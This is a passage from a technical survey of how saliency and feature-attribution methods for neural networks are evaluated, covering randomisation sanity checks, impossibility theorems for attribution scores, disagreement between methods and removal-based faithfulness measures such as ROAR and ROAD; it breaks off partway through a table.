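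Both the gradient and guided backpropagation add up the weights of the active detectors, each multiplied by that detector's influence on the class score. In a random network, this influence is negative as often as positive, so the contributions to the ordinary gradient tend to cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive influences, which cannot cancel. The result is close to the average of the active detectors, and therefore to the image. The class makes no difference, because any class has many positive influences spread at random over the detectors.

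Training has some effect on guided backpropagation maps. Nie and colleagues found that the convolutional layers of a trained VGG-16 network filter out some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. Randomising the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference to the map. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided map stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, guided maps for two randomly chosen classes also differed much less than gradient maps did.

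Sixt and colleagues found a related fault in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that distribute the class score backwards, layer by layer, according to how much each neuron contributed. Some versions count only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its score to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. If the whole score starts on the "cat" side, it becomes $(0.6, 0.4)$ after one layer, $(0.52, 0.48)$ after two and $(0.504, 0.496)$ after three. If it starts on the "dog" side, it becomes $(0.496, 0.504)$ after three layers, so the two explanations are almost the same.

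Each step multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches the form $c\gamma^\top$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. For any starting scores $v$,

$$(c\gamma^\top)v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c.$$

The bracket on the right is a single number, so changing the starting scores can only multiply the whole result by a constant. Software removes this difference when it scales the map for display. In VGG-16, one version of LRP gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

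Sixt and colleagues tested eight kinds of method that alter the backward pass and found that all except DeepLIFT largely ignored the later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other during the backward pass. When they removed this interaction, it also largely ignored the later layers, which is good evidence that they had identified the cause. The ordinary gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion do not have this fault.

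The fault matters less for some uses than for others. Other researchers have used LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sixt and colleagues think a map of low-level features may be enough for this task, because such features predict the disease and the scans contain no conflicting evidence. They suggest the fault went unnoticed for so long partly because the usual test images contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights that object.

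### The constant-shift example

A map can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this by changing how a program stores its images. Suppose one program stores a pixel's brightness as $x$ and another stores it as $z = x + 1$. Two networks take account of the difference:

$$f_1(x) = 2x, \qquad f_2(z) = 2z - 2.$$

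For a pixel with $x = 0.5$, and therefore $z = 1.5$, both networks output 1. Their outputs match for every other pixel value too, because the $-2$ cancels the shift. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but gradient times input gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ for the first and $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ for the second.

Kindermans and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that received the same images in different encodings. Brightness ran from 0 to 1 for one network and from $-1$ to 0 for the other. They adjusted the second network's first layer so that the two always gave the same answers. The networks' gradient maps were identical, as were their guided backpropagation maps, but their gradient times input maps differed.

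An obvious reply is that the baseline should shift too. Black is 0 in the first program and 1 in the second, so comparing both pixels with 0 means comparing the second with something darker than black. With a black baseline in each program, Integrated Gradients gives

$$(0.5 - 0) \times 2 = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad (1.5 - 1) \times 2 = 1.$$

With a baseline of 0 in the second program, the method would correctly give 3, because the output rises from $-2$ at $z = 0$ to 1. Kindermans and colleagues got a matching result in their experiment, where the maps agreed when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in each data set and disagreed when it was zero for both.

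Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the network to cancel it. The darkest pixel value was no longer the right baseline for every pixel, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. The reply still holds in principle, because adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would remove it from the map. But the user would have to know how the data was prepared and what represents an absence of information in it. Kindermans and colleagues worry most about audio and text, where people may be unable to spot an intrusive pattern. Their example is a strong objection to gradient times input, which always uses zero as its baseline, but for Integrated Gradients it is mainly a warning about the choice of baseline. As Kokhlikyan and colleagues note, other researchers have shown that explanations are easy to manipulate, and a map can change greatly while the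 prediction stays the same.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that a trained network and a randomised network can rightly have similar maps, although the randomisation tests assume that the maps should differ. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should depend on the digit, and a randomised network may well respond to it too, so a method that highlights it for both could be right both times. Many ImageNet photographs also show one centred object. In causal terms, the choice of task is a confounder, because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to test the method.

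Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the correct map for a randomised one. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. They trained the network to name the object from one group of classes, which included espresso, and ignore the object from the other group. The randomised network's maps highlighted both photographs, but the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso. This was true for both the gradient and guided backpropagation. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both methods highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

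Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned. This is compatible with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which training determines which patches the convolutional layers let through. But Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is a set of example maps for networks with different training, and it does not address the objection that guided maps for the same network hardly change when they are computed for a different class. Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that an explanation must depend on the network, but they conclude that the tests, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

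The outcome also depends on the kind of data and the measure of similarity. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues began randomising the weights of a language model that classified film reviews, its Integrated Gradients explanations soon stopped resembling the originals. Each word enters the model as a long list of numbers, and the method adds up the scores over the list, so positive and negative scores largely cancel and little of the input's structure survives. For images, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised, but the maps were still considerably similar when measured by SSIM. The same maps could therefore pass or fail the test depending on the measure used.

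Binder and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to randomising the last layer first, because this leaves the activations in earlier layers unchanged. A detector that responds strongly to an image is likely to contribute strongly to the output even when the layers above it are random, so a faithful map should keep some of its original shape. But a method that produces noisy maps scores well easily, because one noisy map does not resemble another. They conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods, and report that its rankings disagree with those from tests of faithfulness to the output.

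Hedström and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the weight test to address two of these problems. In one version, they average the maps over several noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that a method gains less from being noisy. In the other, they replace similarity measures with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is randomised at once. This is quicker, but it relies on a new assumption that a trained network's map should be simpler than a randomised network's. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation reproduces every fine detail of the image in a randomised network and fewer in a trained one, so a map could become more complex in the expected way and still ignore the class.

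### Passing the tests

The original tests are still in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both to networks that locate objects, and *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, gives retraining on random labels as one way to check heatmaps. Researchers also use randomised networks as a baseline for probes.

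*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the weight test the bare minimum for an explanation method. This is right if it means that a faithful method must be able to give different maps for networks that depend on different things. But two networks may depend on the same digit in an image, and a faithful method could then give the same map for both.

A map can depend on the network's weights without being faithful. A program could use the weights to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise as a map. Changing a single weight would change the whole map, so the program would pass the tests, although its maps would contain no information about which pixels matter. Reversing a perfectly faithful map, so that the least important pixels get the highest scores, would also produce a map that depends on the weights. Researchers can also adapt a method to the tests. Gupta and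 Arora (2019) helped existing methods pass by computing a map for every possible label and removing pixels according to a competition between the labels. This may well make the maps more specific to a class, but passing does not establish that the remaining pixels are the ones the network depends on.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with built-in saliency maps. The maps changed considerably when the classifier's weights were randomised, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but a researcher would have to alter the highlighted regions and run the classifier again to find out whether it depends on them.

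## What an attribution score does and does not imply about behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., *PNAS*, 2024) proves that, for a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, using an attribution score to predict what a network would do with a different input may be no better than guessing. An applicant whose income has a high score under one of these methods therefore cannot safely assume that earning a little more would raise the network's output further. Nor can a developer safely assume that a feature with a score near zero has no influence.

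### One score for three functions

Take a network with a single input. The baseline input is 0, the actual input is $x = 1$, and the network computes one of these functions:

$$f_1(z) = z, \qquad f_2(z) = \min(2z, 1), \qquad f_3(z) = \begin{cases} 3z & \text{if } z \le 0.5 \\ 2 - z & \text{if } z > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

All three functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so completeness makes the Integrated Gradients score 1 for each.

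| Function | Integrated Gradients score | Slope at $x = 1$ | Output at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 1 (rising) | 1.2 |
| $f_2$ | 1 | 0 (flat) | 1 |
| $f_3$ | 1 | −1 (falling) | 0.8 |

If the input is income, a rise from 1 to 1.2 helps the applicant under $f_1$, makes no difference under $f_2$ and hurts them under $f_3$, and the applicant cannot tell from the score which effect to expect.

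A score of zero can also mislead. The function $1 - |2z - 1|$ rises from 0 at $z = 0$ to 1 at $z = 1/2$, then falls back to 0 at $z = 1$. The input therefore scores 0 at $z = 1$, even though the output is falling there by 2 per unit of $z$. A developer looking for spurious features would wrongly rule it out.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the question is whether a rise in income from 1 to 1.2 would raise the output. The user sees the attribution scores $\Phi(f)$ that a method gives for the network $f$, and answers "yes" with some probability $h(\Phi(f))$, where $h$ can be any rule for reading the scores. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of a correct answer among the networks for which the answer is "yes", and its specificity is the same for "no":

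$$\text{Sens} = \inf_{f:\,\text{yes}} h(\Phi(f)), \qquad \text{Spec} = \inf_{f:\,\text{no}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big].$$

Someone who ignores the scores and says "yes" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$. These add up to 1, so a user has to exceed that sum to beat guessing. $f_1$ and $f_3$ have the same score but opposite answers. A user who relies on the score and says "yes" for $f_1$ with probability 0.8 must do the same for $f_3$, and is then right about $f_3$ with a probability of only 0.2, which again gives a sum of 1.

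The theorem extends this to networks with many features and to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. If a network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole network. Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear, and so is SHAP when it fills in unknown features independently.

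This requires two assumptions. First, the possible networks must include functions made of several straight pieces, which even modest ReLU networks can compute. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of inputs in question. For a question about incomes between 0.8 and 1.2, a baseline of 0 meets this condition.

The proof constructs two networks with the same scores and opposite answers. Take a network that adds up separate functions $f_j$ of its features. Because the method is linear, the score of feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$, and because it is complete, that score must be

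$$f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j),$$

where $x'_j$ is the baseline value. If the method uses many baselines, the second term is an average over them. Nothing in this formula restricts the slope near $x_j$. One can therefore draw a rising line near $x_j$, and then continue the function outside that range so that it reaches whatever baseline value produces the required score. Repeating this with a falling line gives the second network. Both can have the same output at $x$, so knowing the prediction does not help the user either.

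The theorem limits what a user can infer from Integrated Gradients scores. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no attribution method can have a small set of desirable properties at once, but Integrated Gradients has both of the properties in question.

The theorem does not cover methods without these properties, but they may have the same problem. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for scoring the internal parts of language models and shows that it is neither complete nor linear. When there is only one variable, the method always gives it a score of 0, so it could not distinguish the three functions above.

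### Running the network again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then test it directly on the network. An applicant who wants to know the effect of an income of 1.2 can ask the lender to enter 1.2, and this single query distinguishes all three functions in the table. For a question about a range of values, the user samples several points in that range. This requires no access to gradients or activations, so a customer who can only submit inputs and read outputs could do it.

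The number of queries needed depends on how many features vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives about 5 queries for a question about one feature and about 20,000 for a question about ten. A sample can also miss a narrow dip in the output. Changing one feature without changing another that normally varies with it, such as income without tax paid, may produce an out-of-distribution input.

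The researchers also tested attribution methods on neural networks for eight data sets. They plotted sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every threshold a user might apply to the scores. The curves for Integrated Gradients and SHAP were often close to the diagonal that represents guessing, and repeated queries could do better. The paper gives these results only as curves, so it is hard to say exactly how large the difference was.

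### What the theorem leaves standing

In a linear model, dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the slope, which determines how much any change to the feature changes the output.

The gradient also correctly describes the effect of an infinitesimal change. It is 1, 0 and −1 for the three functions, and the theorem does not apply to it because the gradient is not complete. But it may be wrong about changes of any practical size. The function $z + 0.01\sin(1000z)$ never differs from $z$ by more than 0.01, yet its slope ranges from −9 to 11. At some points the slope is close to −9, even though moving 0.2 to the right raises the output by about 0.2.

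Complete methods give the right answer when the question is about the change in output from the baseline. All three functions output 1 more at $x$ than at the baseline. With several features, a feature's Integrated Gradients score is the sum of its contributions along the path from the baseline. For a lender's scorecard, measuring change from a baseline is close to the comparison in the CFPB's example methods for choosing reasons. Such a comparison can explain why an application failed without identifying what the applicant should change.

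### Whether trained networks resemble the worst case

The proof shows that misleading networks exist, but training may rarely produce them. If people with higher incomes repay their loans more often, a credit network may well learn a function that rises steadily with income, and a user could then safely assume that more income helps an applicant.

There is some evidence that attribution scores work well on networks trained on simple data. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) generated data in which the outcome was the sum of separate effects of 12 features, plus noise. They trained networks on this data and compared the attribution scores with the true effects over 1,000 test cases. Integrated Gradients with an average baseline and methods based on Shapley values correlated strongly with the true effects, even when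 these were not linear. The gradient did badly on this test, but it was very good at identifying the features that mattered in another simulation, where only 10 of 20 did.

This result is favourable to the methods, but it concerns a question that the theorem leaves open. If a network has learned a sum of separate effects, a complete and linear method must return each effect relative to the baseline. Koenen and Wright did not test whether users could predict the result of changing a feature. Their data also had no interactions or correlations between features. Correlations can cause problems even in simple functions, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

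Bilodeau and colleagues answer the objection more directly with their experiments, which tested trained networks on the kind of question the theorem is about. They also prove an average-case result, but any average depends on how likely each function is, and nobody knows this for the functions that training produces.

A user can learn more from an explanation if they already know enough about the network. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down the network's possible predictions for other inputs, beyond what the user could already work out from the prediction. The paper proves that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth has a known limit. Gradients are uninformative if the slope can change arbitrarily fast, but informative if its rate of change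 has a known limit. For example, if the slope at $x$ is 2 and cannot change by more than 4 per unit, the output must keep rising for at least 0.5 units.

The gradient does not supply that limit, so the user has to get it from somewhere else. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations come with information about the network's stability. Their definition of "informative" is also undemanding, since an explanation could meet it by ruling out a few patterns of predictions and still not answer the user's question.

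### Disagreement between methods

Users often compute several explanations of the same prediction, hoping they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most compared the top features, their order and their signs rather than the scores themselves, which are on different scales.

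Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the top $k$ features of two explanations:

- feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists;
- rank agreement also requires the same position;
- sign agreement requires the same sign;
- signed rank agreement requires both.

If one method ranks income, debts and age in that order and another puts debts before income, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is only 1/3. The other two measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, can cover all the features.

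They compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and LIME, which alters the input at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Their tabular data were records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, and 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features each. They also compared the methods on a news classifier and an image classifier.

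On a neural network that predicted the defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, partly because any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, and random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

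Disagreement was worse for news articles, where rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the defendant data. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose the defendant for whom each pair of methods agreed most. Even so, participants said in 68% of responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Of the reasons they gave for relying on one explanation over the other, 33% concerned the method's theory or publication date, 32% were that an explanation matched their intuition,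 and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%.

Choosing an explanation by intuition favours plausible ones and could hide a fault. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and suggested that the data might be biased. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible would have missed the possible bias.

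Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Disagreement between two attribution methods does not alone show that either is wrong. Suppose a model computes $2x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. The gradient scores are 2 and 1, which rank the first feature higher. Gradient times input gives 2 and 3, which rank the second higher. Both methods are exactly right, but the gradient measures how much the output rises when a feature increases by one, while gradient times input measures how much it falls when the feature is set to zero.

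*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods, including all six in Krishna and colleagues' study, fit a linear model to the network, each over a different set of inputs. The gradient uses a vanishingly small neighbourhood of the input, Integrated Gradients uses the line from the baseline to the input, and Kernel SHAP uses copies of the input with some features removed. If no linear model fits the network everywhere, an explanation that fits well over one set of inputs must fit badly over another, so the best explanation depends on which inputs matter to the user.

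Koenen and Wright found similar disagreement on the defendant data and attribute most of it to different baselines. As Sarpong and Commey argue, a conflict between methods is informative only if they share a baseline, a path, a way of altering the input and a way of filling in missing features. For instance, two programs that estimate the same Shapley values should agree, so if they do not, at least one estimate is wrong.

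Agreement between attribution methods does not prove that their scores are correct either. With the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give a score of 1 for all three functions in the table, because completeness requires it. Developers can even train a network to increase agreement, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting them control how much explanation methods disagree in this way. This may spare users conflicting explanations, but two methods can still agree on a score that does not answer the user's question.

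## Measuring faithfulness by removing parts of the input

Most tests of faithfulness use the idea that if a network relies on the parts of an input that an explanation ranks highest, removing them should change its output considerably. A researcher deletes the highest-ranked pixels or words, runs the network again and records how far the output falls. This checks the map against the network's behaviour, whereas the randomisation tests show only whether the map depends on the network's weights.

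### The main measures

A deletion curve plots the network's confidence in its original answer as a program removes pixels from the image, starting with those the saliency map ranks as most important. If the map is faithful, the curve should fall quickly, leaving a small area under it. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so the area under it should be large. Researchers also delete the least important pixels first, in which case confidence should stay high for much longer.

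Let $s(x)$ be the network's score for its original answer, and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ removals. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the score over $L$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x) - s(x^{(k)})\big].$$

Some explanations of texts consist of a rationale, a set of selected words without scores. For a rationale $R$, let $x^{\setminus R}$ be the text without those words and $x^{R}$ the text with only those words. Two common measures are

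$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output depends on the selected words, while a low sufficiency score is good because it means those words are enough to produce the output.

Infidelity applies to attribution scores $\phi$. A program changes the input by random amounts $I$ and compares the change in output that the scores predict with the real one:

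$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower infidelity is better.

### A review with two damning words

Suppose a film review contains the words "awful" and "terrible", and a classifier gives a probability of 0.95 that the review is negative if at least one of these words is present, and 0.5 if neither is.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
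|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| "awful", "terrible" | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 |

The rationale "awful" correctly passes the sufficiency test and correctly fails the comprehensiveness test. The word alone is enough for a negative prediction, but removing it doesn't change the prediction because "terrible" is still in the input. Whether the rationale is faithful depends on whether it is meant to show which words are enough for the prediction or which words the prediction depends on.

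Infidelity depends on which changes the program makes to the input. If it removes one word at a time, the output never changes, so an explanation that gives both words a score of zero has a perfect infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values, 0.225 for each word, have an infidelity of 0.051. If the program also removes both words together, as often as it removes each one alone, the Shapley values have the better infidelity, 0.034 against 0.068 for the zero scores.

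### Inputs unlike the training data

Removal tests have the same flaw as occlusion maps: the altered images are out-of-distribution inputs, and this alone can lower the output.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mainly because it had never been trained on such images.

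### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this retraining into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new networks' accuracy, the better the map. They ran the test on ImageNet, a set of bird photographs and a set of food photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector.

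| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy on ImageNet after removing the top 90% |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41% |

Removing the pixels that the three basic methods ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. The result was the same on the other data sets, except that guided backpropagation was slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. The two successful methods start from gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these maps, and VarGrad computes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two methods did so well.

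The basic methods did badly partly because the test ranked pixels with large negative scores last, although these pixels may affect the output as much as those with large positive scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking the pixels, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. With Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and some other methods did much better.

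### Objections to ROAR

Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but it also replaces the network that the maps were supposed to explain. *GANMEX* (2020), which presents a method for choosing baselines, makes this objection and concludes that ROAR mainly indicates whether a saliency method finds the data set's key features. Suppose every negative review in a data set contains both "awful" and "terrible", and a network relies only on "awful". An explanation that highlights "awful" is faithful. But if ROAR deletes "awful" from every review, the new network will learn to use "terrible", its accuracy will not fall, and the explanation will get the worst possible score.

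Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. They also remove several fractions of the pixels, because accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of the same information is gone. A good ROAR score is therefore more meaningful than a bad one, but good scores have a problem too.

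*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a ranking can get a good score without containing any information about the network. The paper compares two random ways of removing half the pixels from photographs of 200 bird species. Retrained networks were 70.99% accurate when scattered pixels were removed, but only 28.15% accurate when a single rectangle was removed. The results differ because neighbouring pixels are similar, so losing a scattered pixel removes little information.

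They then blurred real saliency maps before running ROAR. This improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some of the differences were small. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map. A blurred map might still be more faithful if blurring averages out noise, but the random rectangles show that concentrating the removed pixels in one place is enough to improve the score. This may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

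### Hiding the shape of the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed area can also reveal an image's class. If a map highlights a horse, painting the highlighted pixels grey leaves a grey silhouette of the horse. To measure this effect, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the outlines of the removed areas. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. ROAR can therefore penalise a map for outlining the object well.

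Their remedy is to fill the hole less conspicuously. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours,

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}),$$

plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves their equations together.

This made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also made much less difference. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were.

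They therefore dropped the retraining and called the new test ROAD, for "remove and debias". It takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time, and it tests the original network, which answers the objection in *GANMEX*. But it still favours blurred maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels predict a single missing pixel well, but not the middle of a large hole.

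### Measures that disagree

Several studies have compared removal measures with each other. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) scored four saliency methods and an edge detector, using one convolutional network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

The ranking of the methods depended on the order of removal. When the pixels rated most important were removed first, gradient times input and SHAP did best. When those rated least important were removed first, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this is partly because painting over an edge in the average colour leaves the edge visible. Maps that highlight edges therefore do badly when the most important pixels are removed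 first. They do well in the reverse order because the pixels they rate least important are in large areas of uniform colour, which contain little information.

The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods have the same ranking for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. The method with the best average score may therefore not give the best map for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied only one network and one task, so their results show that removal measures can be unreliable but not that they always are.

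*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The tests used 116 scans and removed patches in four ways. Three replaced a patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's calculations, so it needs no replacement colour. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for a random ranking and three of the saliency methods.

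| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM and Gradient Attention Rollout (which combines attention weights with gradients) all perform about as well as random, with HiResCAM slightly worse. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. The black was far darker than anything in the test scans, so even randomly placed patches probably disrupted the network. Whether Grad-CAM or Gradient Attention Rollout scores higher depends on the replacement, but the differences between them are within the margin of error.

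Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking for transformers. It avoids artificial colours, but a scan with missing patches still differs from the network's training data unless its developers trained it on masked inputs. The classifier was also right only 57% of the time, and the same methods may not do best on a more accurate one.

### Keeping the same number of words

Removal measures for language models can have the simpler fault of favouring attribution methods that give high scores to many words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for which higher values are better. To measure soft sufficiency, a program keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. When more words have high scores, the program keeps more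 of the text, which makes it easier for the model to produce its original output.

In a test on film reviews with a version of the language model Llama, random scores beat every established method. They kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while DeepLIFT kept 20 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.087.

Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words. It raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

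$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, if every word has a score of 0.25 and the target is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.5. They then averaged the results over many values of $\pi$, for two language models and five data sets.

After the correction, every method had a better average sufficiency than random scores, but no method was clearly the best. The advantage appeared mostly when the program kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the methods are poor at picking out the few most important words or because the models need more context to do the task.

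The paper's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models, but the evidence for its advantage is weak. For one model, its lead came from a single data set of yes/no questions. On the other four data sets, it averaged 0.550, compared with 0.567 for raw attention weights. For the other model, Grad-ELLM scored 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random attributions.

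### Why measures can rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement would remain even if every measurement were perfect. They divide each measure into three parts: the altered inputs it compares with the original, the rule for judging the network's response to each one, and the method for combining these judgements into one number. Comprehensiveness uses one altered input, the text without the rationale, and treats a larger fall in the score as better. Infidelity uses many random changes, measures how well the attribution scores predict the effect of each, and takes the average. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight measures this way, but ROAR does not fit the scheme because it changes the network as well as the input.

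They also prove that three measures can contradict each other on a single input. In their example, a model with four features gives a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation's rationale is its two highest-scoring features.

| Attribution scores | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
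|---|---|---|---|---|
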